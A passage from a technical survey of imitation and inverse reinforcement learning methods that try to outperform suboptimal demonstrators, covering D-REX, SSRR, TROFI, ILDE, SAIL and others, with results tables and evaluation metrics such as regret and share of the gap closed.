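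D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than a random policy and that adding more noise to the cloned policy makes it worse. The first assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It rules out the chess player who secretly wants to lose, because that player would lose more often by moving at random. It is also much weaker than assuming that the demonstrator is nearly optimal.

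For the second part, Brown and colleagues offer a simple calculation. Suppose that the clone picks the right action with probability β in every state, and that a random action is almost never right because there are so many. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong actions is

T × [ 1 − β(1 − ε) ]

With β = 0.6 and T = 100, the clone makes 40 errors without noise, 70 at ε = 0.5 and 100 at ε = 1. But β isn't the same everywhere. If the clone always takes the same wrong turn at one junction, random actions there can only help, so ranking by noise makes the wrong turn look like good driving. A mistake the demonstrator makes consistently can therefore mislead D-REX, just as it misleads a majority vote.

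The researchers compared D-REX with the agent that earned one point per time step:

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Pong. It also did so on two simulated robots, scoring 2,072 against 1,168 on Hopper and 973 against 188 on HalfCheetah. Brown and colleagues attribute the Q*bert score to a "known loophole" that allows almost unlimited points, but they don't say whether it is the trick that T-REX found. They report an average gain of 39% on Atari, excluding Q*bert.

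The agent with the constant reward also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. In those games, an incentive to survive could explain much of D-REX's lead over the demonstrator. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence that D-REX learned something about the goal. An agent can prolong both games by doing nothing, and the agent with the constant reward scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest.

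D-REX had the same problem in early attempts. The agent sometimes stayed on the start screen and collected a small reward at every step. The demonstrations hadn't shown that doing nothing is a bad strategy in most games, so the researchers added four recordings of an idle agent and ranked them below everything else.

### When an improvement is guaranteed

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a policy trained on an inferred reward is certain to outperform the demonstrations on average. It applies to inferred rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Theorem 1 guarantees an improvement if

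J(optimal policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

The left side is how far the demonstrator's return falls below the best possible return. On the right, the feature gap ε_Φ is the largest difference, over all features, between the learned and optimal policies' feature expectations. The reward error ‖ε‖∞ is the largest difference, over all states, between the inferred and hidden rewards.

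With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 and a feature gap of 0.3, the right side is

0.3 + 2 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.5

so the demonstrator must fall more than 0.5 short of optimal. At a discount factor of 0.99, the reward-error term alone is 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2, because a small error in every state adds up over a longer future. Whether 2 is a lot depends on the task. If every step can earn up to one point, the maximum return at this discount factor is 100, and a shortfall of 2 is small. But if the only reward is a single point for reaching a goal, nobody can fall more than 1 short, and the theorem can't guarantee an improvement.

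The proof shows that the learned policy's shortfall is at most the right side of the inequality. If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than this bound, the learned policy must be better. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat, provided their behaviour still reveals the reward accurately. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner that does not meet it may still do better than its demonstrator.

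The learner can't check the condition, because the shortfalls and the reward error depend on the hidden reward. Even computing the feature gap requires knowing how the optimal policy behaves, and a learner that knew this could copy that policy.

### How rankings narrow down the reward

Rankings are meant to reduce the reward error in Theorem 1. Brown and colleagues first show that a ranking can reveal differences between options that an expert never chooses. A learner that only sees a driver take the motorway cannot tell whether a slow country road is better than a road that ends in a river. A ranking of the three routes would provide this information, which the learner would need if the motorway closed.

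They then define ambiguity as the volume of possible weights that remain consistent with the evidence. A complete ranking of all policies never leaves more ambiguity than knowing only which policy is best, since the ranking includes that fact. Each ranked pair also divides the space of weights in two, like the condition w₂ < −⅔w₁ in the driving example, and rules out one side. If the dividing lines were random, each comparison would eliminate about half of the remaining wrong weights. The number of comparisons needed to eliminate x% of them would be

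k = log₂( 1 / (1 − x/100) )

By this formula, seven comparisons are enough to eliminate 99%.

Real comparisons are less informative. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample random dividing lines from the true reward, and recordings from a single demonstrator tend to differ in similar ways. If two features always increase together in the recordings, no ranking can show which one matters. Rankings can even lead to a badly wrong reward, as in the construction from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*.

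### Does more noise mean worse behaviour?

D-REX's ranking relies on performance falling as noise increases, which *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns may not happen in more complex tasks. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that even when the ranking is correct, D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and ignores how far apart they are.

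Suppose three recordings with 0%, 1% and 100% noise have true returns of 100, 99 and 0. Chen and colleagues prove that, for fixed predictions at the two ends, the pairwise loss is lowest when the middle prediction is halfway between them. If the end predictions are 100 and 0, the loss is lowest at a middle prediction of 50, although the true return is 99. The same would hold if the middle recording had 50% noise. The proof assumes that the three predicted returns can be set independently, but a real network has to give a state the same reward in every recording, so the distortion is probably smaller in practice.

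The researchers measured the true relationship by adding noise to well-trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Performance usually followed an S-shaped curve, which a sigmoid function with four adjustable numbers fitted almost perfectly (an average R² of 0.996, against 0.812 for D-REX's assumption). The position and steepness of the curve varied between tasks. Their method, SSRR, estimates the curve for each task without access to the true reward:

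1. Adversarial training on the demonstrations produces an initial policy and an initial reward.
2. The policy runs at many noise levels, and the initial reward scores each recording.
3. A sigmoid fitted to these scores smooths out their errors and gives an estimated return for each noise level.
4. A new network learns a reward whose total over each recording matches that estimate, and reinforcement learning optimises it.

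They also add noise during the adversarial training, so that the initial reward has some experience of bad behaviour before it has to judge any. The final policies scored as follows on the hidden reward:

| Simulated robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

This is a large improvement, but only part of it comes from fitting the curve. On Hopper, when the methods learned from a noisy clone, the rewards they inferred had almost no correlation with the true one (−0.05 for SSRR and −0.02 for D-REX). With recordings from the noisy adversarial training, the correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.88, so better recordings made most of the difference. On Ant the curve mattered more, since the same kind of recordings gave SSRR a correlation of 0.97 and D-REX only 0.20. For each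 method, Chen and colleagues inferred five rewards and trained a policy on the one that best matched the true reward, which a learner without access to the true reward couldn't do.

They also taught a robot arm to hit a table-tennis ball with topspin. A person guided the arm through five deliberately mediocre strokes. The learned stroke returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations, and the ball's downward acceleration, their measure of spin, was 14% higher. (The abstract gives the gain in topspin as 40%.) The comparison includes only successful strokes, which made up 75% of the robot's attempts. The demonstrated strokes all cleared the net, if only narrowly, so the robot may have given up some reliability for speed and spin.

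A year later, the same researchers addressed other limits of noise in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021). They point out that random actions do little harm while a robot is idle but a lot in the middle of a manoeuvre, so two recordings with the same noise level can differ greatly in quality. Noise also can't produce behaviour much worse than random. A robot that acts at random stays roughly where it is, so the recordings never show a robot running backwards, which would earn even less reward.

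Their alternative, S3RR, weakens the learner instead of disturbing its actions. It trains several policies with fewer demonstrations, with smaller networks, or with a penalty that pushes more of the network's connections to zero, and assumes that the more restricted policies are worse. The best demonstrations in this experiment scored 1,246 on HalfCheetah and 1,559 on Ant:

| How S3RR weakens the learner | HalfCheetah: correlation with true reward | HalfCheetah: return | Ant: correlation with true reward | Ant: return |
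|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.94 | 573 | 0.94 | 956 |
| Smaller network | 0.98 | 4,968 | 0.82 | 944 |
| Fewer connections | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.74 | 952 |

The best HalfCheetah policy earned more than six times as much as the best demonstration. But every Ant policy did worse than the average demonstration, including one whose inferred reward had a correlation of 0.94 with the true reward. Evidently, a reward can score recorded behaviour accurately and still be a poor target for optimisation. The new assumption also failed in some cases. Policies trained with penalties of 1 and 100 behaved well, but one trained with a penalty of 10 acted at random. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single way of making behaviour worse is likely to suit every task.

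### Rankings for fixed datasets and robots

T-REX and its successors train their policies by trial and error, which is slow or dangerous outside a simulator. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to a fixed set of recordings. It learns a T-REX reward from a ranked subset, uses it to label every step in the full dataset, and trains a policy on the labelled data without further trial and error. The training method favours actions with a high estimated value but penalises departures from the recorded actions.

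On 12 datasets of simulated robot movement, with scores scaled so that 100 is roughly an expert's level, TROFI averaged 85. The same training method averaged 83 with the true reward and 36 with a constant one, and behavioural cloning averaged 49. The test conditions favoured TROFI, because Sestini and colleagues ranked the recordings by their true returns instead of asking people to rank them, and chose the best size of ranked subset for each dataset. When the recordings came from an expert, TROFI did not consistently outperform cloning.

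The inferred reward did better than the true one because it was easier to optimise, not because it described the goal better. Sestini and colleagues found that the learner could estimate future returns more accurately under the inferred reward, and that rescaling the true reward also improved the results on one dataset. They also tested TROFI in a 3D game, where it scored 34.5, compared with 34.4 for the true reward, 33.8 for cloning and 33.1 for a constant reward. These scores are too close to show much about whether rankings can replace a designed reward.

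Recent work applies rankings to other kinds of agent and on a much larger scale. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses T-REX to learn a reward for business software agents from ranked records of their behaviour. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a general reward model for robots on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. The model learns from comparisons between successful and failed attempts at a task, and between videos of the right task and the wrong one. It also learns from successful videos that were partly rewound, so that the robot appears to undo its work. Rewinding has the same purpose as D-REX's noise, but undoing progress is more clearly worse behaviour. The model compares clips of eight frames each, which stops it from treating a longer recording as a better one.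 Liang and colleagues report that robots trained with the help of this reward had success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative.

*Robometer* also assumes that progress rises steadily through a successful demonstration, which isn't true when the operator fumbles and tries again. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns these retries into comparisons. An annotator marks the moment when a correction begins, and a pairwise loss trains the model to score that moment lower than the situation before the mistake and the situation after the recovery. On four tasks with a real robot arm, this model scored the situation before a mistake above the moment of retry 74% of the time, compared with 9% for *Robometer*.

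Qin and colleagues then used these values to weight each recorded action in behavioural cloning. The resulting policies succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 41% for ordinary cloning and 63% for weights based on steady progress. The researchers did not compare the robot with its human operators. Because the policy learns only from recorded actions, the method can filter out the operators' mistakes but does not search for a better way to do the task.

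## Assumptions about the expert's limits, the environment and the task

Qin and colleagues' method needs an annotator to mark the operators' mistakes, and T-REX needs someone to rank the recordings. Without such labels, a learner needs another reason to treat one recorded action as better than another. This can be an assumption about how experts go wrong, what the learner can observe and try, which rewards are possible, or what people generally want from a task.

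### Treating rare choices as mistakes

Suppose that a driver passes the same junction every day and takes road A 73% of the time and road B 27%. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the difference in value between the roads is

Q*(A) − Q*(B) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

A learner that assumes this model treats B as a mistake and always takes A. If A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, the driver averages 0.73 and the learner gets 1.

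But suppose the driver listens to the traffic news, which the learner can't hear, and takes B only on the 27% of days when A is blocked. If the open road earns 1 and the wrong road earns 0, the driver earns 1 every day and the learner averages 0.73. Recordings that show only which road the driver took look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't help.

*Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (Huo, Wang and Xu) describes an expert for whom the Boltzmann model is right, one who always picks the action that seems best but misjudges each action's value by a random amount. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the expert's choices follow the Boltzmann formula, and smaller errors mean a larger β. The errors must also be drawn anew for each choice. A driver who always overrates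 road B doesn't fit the model, and neither does one who knows about the traffic.

They also prove a condition under which a learner is certain to beat the average demonstration, without requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of features:

V* − V(demonstrations) > 2√2 × R_max × √D / (1 − γ)²

V* is the best possible return, R_max is the largest reward in any one step, and D falls as the learned policy becomes less random. The condition is very strict because a demonstrator's return can be at most 2R_max / (1 − γ) below the best return, so the inequality can hold only if √D is below (1 − γ)/√2, or about 0.007 when γ is 0.99. The learned policy must already be close to optimal. In practice, Huo and colleagues use a version of D-REX that accounts for the distance between two noise levels, and they report better results than earlier methods on Atari games and simulated robots.

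### Choosing which demonstrations to request

A noise model is more useful if the learner can choose where the expert starts. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that knows everything about a task except its reward. It also knows the expert's β and starts with a probability for each possible reward. After each demonstration it updates these probabilities and picks the next starting point. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and a policy π meets this standard if

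P( J(best policy) − J(π) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability reflects the learner's remaining uncertainty about the reward. The comparison is with the best possible policy, not with the expert. If the expert falls 0.5 short of the best return, a policy that meets the standard with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 beats the expert by at least 0.4 with 90% probability. This is possible because a Boltzmann-rational expert sometimes takes bad actions, while the learner can settle on the best action in each situation.

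An earlier method requested demonstrations where the expert's choices seemed least predictable. Bajgar and colleagues show that this can fail completely. In their example, the agent can't leave a "jail" cell, and all actions there are equally useless, so the expert acts at random. The earlier method therefore keeps requesting demonstrations there and learns nothing. Their method picks the starting point that should reveal most about whether the learner's current choices are right, nearly right or wrong. It found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 versions of the task.

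They also prove an upper limit on the expected number of requests, but it is far too high to be useful in practice. For a grid with 100 cells, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.5 trillion. In an experiment on a grid of that size with the same β, a version of the method that concentrates on frequently visited cells met the standard after about 50 requests, each for a single action. By then the learner's policy was optimal, and so better than the expert's. However, the simulated expert followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, and the researchers gave the learner the correct β and the distribution from which they had drawn the rewards. The experiment shows how much a learner can gain from a correct noise model, but it did not test whether people's behavior fits such a model.

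### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When several people provide demonstrations, their skill may vary by an unknown amount. *Imitating the Imperfect* models every demonstrator as a mixture of the same two policies, one optimal and one worse. Demonstrator i's data comes from the optimal policy with probability αᵢ, and the learner has to estimate each αᵢ.

It does this by training a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each recorded action. Suppose one demonstrator has an α of 0.9, another has an α of 0.1, and both recorded the same amount of data. An action that only the optimal policy takes comes from the first demonstrator 90% of the time, while one that only the worse policy takes comes from the second 90% of the time. The classifier's predictions therefore separate the two kinds of action.

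The data don't show which kind of action is better, because swapping the labels "optimal" and "worse" and replacing every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ fits them equally well. The chess player who may want to lose presents the same problem. The researchers solve it by asking an expert to check five recorded actions, though they found that checking one works about as well. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to take actions that the model scores as likely to be optimal, while the model continues to learn.

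To test the method, the researchers trained simulated robots with the true reward and saved a strong final policy and a weak early one. They mixed data from the two to create six demonstrators. The strong policy supplied between 10% and 90% of each demonstrator's data in a mixed-skill group, and between 5% and 15% in a low-skill group. The table estimates the best demonstrator's return by averaging the returns of the two policies in that demonstrator's proportions:

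| Simulated robot | Strong policy | Mixed skill: best demonstrator | Mixed skill: learner | Low skill: best demonstrator | Low skill: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 6,216 | 6,085 | 2,091 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 14,756 | 8,751 | 5,818 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 310 | 305 | 86 | 195 |
| Walker | 5,639 | 5,130 | 3,959 | 1,317 | 2,962 |

The learner passes the best-expert test on all four robots with the low-skill group, but on none with the mixed-skill group. With that group, it scores below the average demonstration on HalfCheetah, which scored 9,989. It does not reach the strong policy's return with either group. The method succeeds by finding good behaviour that is already in the data. Its main theorem likewise shows that, under strict conditions, maximising the learned score reproduces the optimal policy.

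Although the demonstrators' skill is described as unknown, the learner also needs an estimate of how much of the data is good, and the researchers set this to the true average of 50% or 10%. When they used 20% instead of 10% for the low-skill Ant group, the return fell from 5,932 to 1,757. The method also depends on demonstrators differing only in skill. If one driver keeps to the left of the lane and another to the right, a classifier can tell them apart by a habit unrelated to skill.

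### What the learner can observe and try

After inferring a reward, the learner must still find a policy that earns more of it than the demonstrations did. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to every action. T-REX and D-REX require only that the learner can practise. Practising in a simulator is safe, but the resulting policy may fail in the real environment if the simulator is inaccurate.

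Even with an accurate simulator, the learner may lack information that the expert had. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns from people how to pick fruit. A person feels whether a fruit is ripe and leaves it on the branch if it is too hard. A robot without a sense of touch should turn the fruit to inspect every side, but people never demonstrate this because they don't need to.

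They also adapt a classic puzzle with two doors. One hides gold, worth 10 points, and the other a tiger, worth −100. The expert knows where the tiger is and always opens the other door. The gold is behind each door half the time, so a learner that can't see the tiger concludes that the expert chooses at random. Ignoring discounting, the returns are:

- The expert earns 10.
- A learner that copies the expert's choices averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45.
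- A learner that first listens for the tiger, at a cost of 1 point, earns 9 if its hearing is perfect.

The listening learner does much better than the copy but still slightly worse than the expert, who doesn't have to give up reward to get the information. A learner can therefore close an observation gap without outperforming the expert, though one that ignores the gap may be unable to do either.

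The demonstrations can't show whether listening is worthwhile, because the expert never listens. If it cost more than 55 points, guessing would be better. Vuorio and colleagues' method, BIG, gets the missing information from the designer:

1. The learner infers a range of plausible rewards from the demonstrations, allowing for conditions that the expert could see and it can't.
2. The designer adds an estimate of what it costs to explore in important situations that the demonstrations don't cover.
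3. The learner trains in a simulator where the hidden conditions vary, and learns when gathering information is worth the cost.

In experiments, BIG explored when the expert had extra information and followed the demonstrations when the expert did not. The method also assumes that the list of reward features is known and that the simulator's hidden conditions vary as they will in use. At the road junction, such a learner would allow that the driver might have known about the traffic, and could look for signs of congestion before choosing a route.

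### Limiting the possible rewards

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* assumes that the true reward belongs to a known list of candidates and allows the demonstrator to follow any policy. This suits a designer who knows little about the expert but a good deal about what could count as success. For mathematics problems, it means modelling what makes a solution correct instead of how particular students write. When every demonstration is correct, this assumption is strictly weaker than assuming that the demonstrator comes from a short list. However, the usual form of cloning can fail under it, because a single reward may allow countless ways to answer.

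Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, builds on that paper with a voting method. In the simplest case, answers are either right or wrong and every demonstration is right:

1. Give every candidate reward the same weight.
2. For each question, choose the answer that has the most weight behind it, counting every candidate that would mark it correct.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and discard every candidate that would mark it wrong.
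4. Double the weight of each candidate that would mark the demonstrator's answer correct and the learner's answer wrong.

The total weight never grows, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's. Step 3 never lowers the true reward's weight, and doubles it each time the learner makes a mistake. With N candidates, the true reward starts with 1/N of the total weight, so its weight can double at most log₂ N times. With 1,024 candidates, the learner gives at most ten wrong answers, however many questions it faces, even though nobody tells it which answers were wrong.

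This learner can't exceed its demonstrator, who is always right. For imperfect demonstrators, the guarantee in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* is

V(learner) ≥ V(demonstrator) − ε

where V is the average reward per question. This is only a guarantee of coming close to the demonstrator. Unlike Syed and Schapire's theorem, it includes no term for a certain advantage.

Requiring a guarantee that holds for every possible demonstrator can prevent the learner from doing better than the demonstrator. Suppose that the right response to an obstacle is either to brake or to swerve, and that the demonstrator brakes 60% of the time and swerves 40%. The demonstrator then succeeds 60% of the time if braking is right and 40% if swerving is right. To do at least as well in both cases, the learner must also brake 60% of the time and swerve 40%, which copies the demonstrator exactly. Always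 braking would succeed every time if braking is right but never if swerving is right, so the learner can justify it only by assuming that the demonstrator is right more often than wrong. A Boltzmann model with a positive β includes this assumption.

A learner can need far fewer demonstrations when it may give several answers and only the best one counts. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) consider a demonstrator who chooses between two answers and is right only slightly more often than chance, with probability ½ + 2ε. A learner limited to one answer needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε² to detect this slight preference. If it is allowed two answers, it can give both and always be right.

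Even in the worst case, allowing two or more answers provably reduces the growth in the number of demonstrations needed to 1/ε. With 1,024 candidate rewards and 95% confidence, about 4,000 demonstrations are enough for a learner with two answers to come within 0.01 of any demonstrator, and about 2,500 are enough with four answers.

In the example with two answers, the learner outperforms the demonstrator, but it gives two answers to the demonstrator's one. If ε is 0.01, the demonstrator is right 52% of the time, and the learner's pair of answers always includes the right one. A demonstrator with two independent attempts would include it 77% of the time. The theorem guarantees only that the learner comes close to the demonstrator's performance with a single answer, and someone has to recognise which of the learner's answers is right.

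Dewasurendra extends the approach from a finite list of rewards to rewards with continuous parameters by running the vote at many levels of precision at once. If every demonstration is optimal, the learner's total loss stays below a limit that grows with the number of parameters but not with the number of questions. For example, with ten parameters and a typical value for the formula's other constant, the learner loses less than 48 points in total, where each question is worth at most 1 point.

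With imperfect demonstrations, the limit also includes a multiple of the demonstrator's total loss. If the demonstrator loses 0.1 points per question, the learner may keep losing points at a similar rate indefinitely. Dewasurendra also tested the method on ten users from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, treating their ratings as imperfect demonstrations. The learner lost less on average than a policy based on the demonstrated ratings. The theorem doesn't guarantee this improvement, which depends on a simple two-dimensional model of what each user likes.

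### Goals that the designer supplies

Some methods outperform demonstrations by adding a separate goal, such as novelty or speed. One test of how much these methods learn about the demonstrator's goal is whether a demonstrator with a different goal would have led to a different policy. Syed and Schapire's algorithm failed this test with the bad driver, since it drove just as well without demonstrations.

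Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, present ILDE, an algorithm that combines three rewards. The first is an imitation reward similar to GAIL's. The second is a novelty bonus based on a model that learns from the demonstrations to predict what happens next. The agent earns a larger bonus where this model is wrong. The third is an exploration bonus for reaching states unlike those the agent has visited recently.

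The researchers tested ILDE on six Atari games. For each game, the learner received only the first tenth of a recording that ended when the expert lost a life. They also removed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered:

| Game | Expert | Imitation reward only | Both bonuses, no imitation reward | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,918 | 91 | 11,453 | 11,453 |
| Demon Attack | 8,820 | 979 | 60,931 | 64,498 |
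| Battle Zone | 22,410 | 5,081 | 43,708 | 59,109 |
| Q*bert | 6,246 | 3,754 | 54,169 | 70,566 |
| Krull | 6,520 | 7,937 | 27,495 | 23,716 |
| Star Gunner | 22,495 | 219 | 16,526 | 25,361 |

ILDE beat the expert's average in every game, and its scores averaged 5.33 times the expert's. Without the imitation reward, its scores still averaged 4.71 times the expert's, so most of the gain came from the two bonuses. The demonstrations still had some influence, because the novelty bonus depends on a model trained on them. Scores varied a lot between training runs. In Star Gunner, the standard deviation of 38,557 was larger than the average score.

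These games reward novelty because a player who survives and advances keeps seeing new things. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE succeeds partly because of this, and not only because it infers the expert's intention. On four simulated robot tasks, the improvement over an earlier novelty-based method was smaller, and on Walker the scores were almost the same (998 and 997). Their theorem shows that a version of ILDE approaches the best policy for the combined objective, but that objective may differ from the hidden reward. For example, a driver rewarded for novelty may discover a shortcut, but would also be rewarded for crashing in a new way.

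Completing the task faster is a more modest goal, and it relies more on the demonstrator to show how the task is done. A cloned policy copies the operator's slow pace, as in Li and colleagues' joystick experiment. Kim, Kim and Lim point out in *Time Optimal Execution of Action Chunk Policies Beyond Demonstration Speed* that simply playing the actions faster causes large errors, because the robot no longer responds as it did during the demonstrations.

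*SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this without a learned reward or trial-and-error practice. Its policy learns the positions the robot reached, not the ones the operator commanded, and a more precise controller follows them. SAIL also keeps successive plans consistent, unless the robot has drifted too far from its previous plan. The robot slows down for delicate steps such as grasping, and it continues with the old plan while the policy computes the next one.

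In simulation, SAIL lifted a block almost four times as fast as the demonstrator and succeeded every time. It moved a can 3.2 times as fast, though its success rate was 92%, compared with 97% for a policy at normal speed. On a task that needed more precision, it was only 1.2 times as fast. The researchers then tried seven tasks on real robots, with ten attempts each, and compared SAIL with a policy that simply ran faster:

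| Task | Simple speed-up: success | Simple speed-up: speed | SAIL: success | SAIL: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 10% | 1.9× | 40% | 1.8× |
| Wiping a board | 90% | 2.3× | 70% | 3.3× |
| Baking | 90% | 2.3× | 100% | 2.5× |
| Folding cloth | 10% | 2.1× | 30% | 2.2× |
| Plating fruit | 60% | 1.7× | 80% | 2.7× |
| Packing chicken | 40% | 1.3× | 90% | 2.3× |
| Serving with two arms | 40% | 1.4× | 70% | 2.4× |

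The speeds are relative to the demonstrations and are measured only on successful attempts. SAIL was more reliable on six of the seven tasks, but the real-robot comparison included no policy at normal speed, so it doesn't show how much the extra speed reduced reliability.

SAIL's behavior depends only partly on what the demonstrator intended. If the operator had stacked plates instead of cups, the robot would have learned to stack plates. But if the operator had moved slowly on purpose, SAIL would still have tried to go faster, except at the steps it classes as delicate. In the simulated can task, the extra momentum from moving faster sometimes threw the can out of the robot's reach.

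The demonstrations can provide some evidence about where speed is harmless. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the demonstrated actions vary and speeds up the most variable parts the most, since precision probably matters less there. The resulting policies ran up to three times as fast and completed tasks about as reliably as before. Some succeeded more often, which the researchers attribute to having fewer decisions to make. The designer still supplies the assumption that the robot should move faster, since the variation only suggests where it can.

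Even when everyone agrees that faster is better, the designer has to decide how much reliability to give up for speed. SAIL reached its highest speed on a real robot when wiping the board, the one task where it failed more often than the simple speed-up. The researchers suggest that their controller couldn't adapt to constant contact with the board at high speed. Shreyas Kousik, one of the researchers, says in Georgia Tech's account of the project that slowing down is sometimes the right decision.

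If a failed attempt wastes only time, and takes as long as a successful one, SAIL wipes about 4.0 boards a minute and the simple speed-up 3.7. On the researchers' own measure, which also subtracts a penalty for each failure, the simple speed-up scores higher, with 3.48 to SAIL's 3.18. Which policy is better depends on how much a failure matters, and the recordings of people wiping the board don't show how much it matters.

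## How the gap between imitation and the hidden objective is measured

Most experiments in this field fix the score in advance. Researchers pick a task with a known reward R*, hide that reward from the learner, and use it only to score the finished policy. This avoids the problem seen with SAIL's board-wiping robot, where two reasonable scores favour different policies.

### The hidden-reward test

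One way to measure the gap is to train a policy on the inferred reward and examine its rollouts, or recorded runs. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* and trace it to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. The result depends heavily on which demonstrators, hidden information and comparison policies the researchers choose.

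Partly trained agents are popular demonstrators because researchers can choose how skilled they are. For T-REX's robot tasks, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward for 500 steps, saved its policy after every fifth step, and recorded one run from each saved policy. The learner received only the worst 9 to 40 runs. These demonstrators suit the theory because an agent trained on R* is trying to maximise R*. Human players may have other aims, and their mistakes may follow different patterns. When Brown and colleagues used recordings of novice players, they still chose and ranked the 12 demonstrations by game score.

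The screen can reveal information about R* to a learner that sees it. Brown and colleagues therefore masked the score, the number of lives, and other signs of progress, such as the car's position in the race in Enduro and the number of enemy ships left in Beam Rider.

The usual baselines are cloning and GAIL, which can be easy to beat. In the T-REX experiments on eight Atari games, a clone scored below the average demonstration in every game, and GAIL scored above it in only one. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that many papers give the learner only every n-th step of each demonstration, which makes the task harder for cloning and has little practical justification. Beating the demonstrator is therefore a more demanding test than beating a rival algorithm. Comparing against an agent with a constant reward, as in the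 D-REX paper, also helps show how much of a gain depends on information from the demonstrations.

### Regret and the share of the gap closed

Beating the demonstrator doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. Regret measures this as the difference between the best possible return and the policy's return:

regret(π) = J(best policy) − J(π)

The share of the gap closed compares the learner's improvement with the largest improvement possible:

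share = [ J(learner) − J(demonstrator) ] ÷ [ J(best policy) − J(demonstrator) ]

If the demonstrator scores 40, the learner 70 and the best policy 100, then the demonstrator's regret is 60 and the learner's is 30. The learner has therefore closed 30/60, or 50%, of the gap. A learner that matches the demonstrator closes 0%, and one that does worse gets a negative percentage.

Many papers use a scale on which the demonstrator scores 1, described in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024). If a random policy's raw score of 10 counts as 0 and the demonstrator's raw score of 40 counts as 1, a learner with a raw score of 70 gets (70 − 10)/(40 − 10) = 2. The result would be 2 whether the best policy scored 75 or 7,500, so it doesn't measure how close the learner is to optimal.

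The T-REX results show how much the choice of measure matters. Brown and colleagues also trained agents on the true reward, which gives an estimate of the best possible performance. The scores below are distances travelled, and the gap starts from the best demonstration:

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Agent with true reward | T-REX ÷ best demonstration | Share of gap closed |
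|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 | 3.7 | 18% |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 | 1.6 | 49% |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 | 4.1 | 93% |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 | 3.2 | 2% |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 | 0.1 | −37% |

With Ant's worst 12 demonstrations, T-REX more than tripled the best recorded distance but closed only 2% of the gap. On HalfCheetah, where the demonstrations were better, T-REX improved by a smaller multiple but moved much further towards good performance.

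The share is only as reliable as the estimate of the best policy. If the reference agent in the earlier example scored 90 instead of 100, the same learner's share would rise from 50% to 60%. The share can exceed 100%, as it would for TROFI, whose policy slightly outscored one trained on the true reward.

### Comparing inferred and true returns

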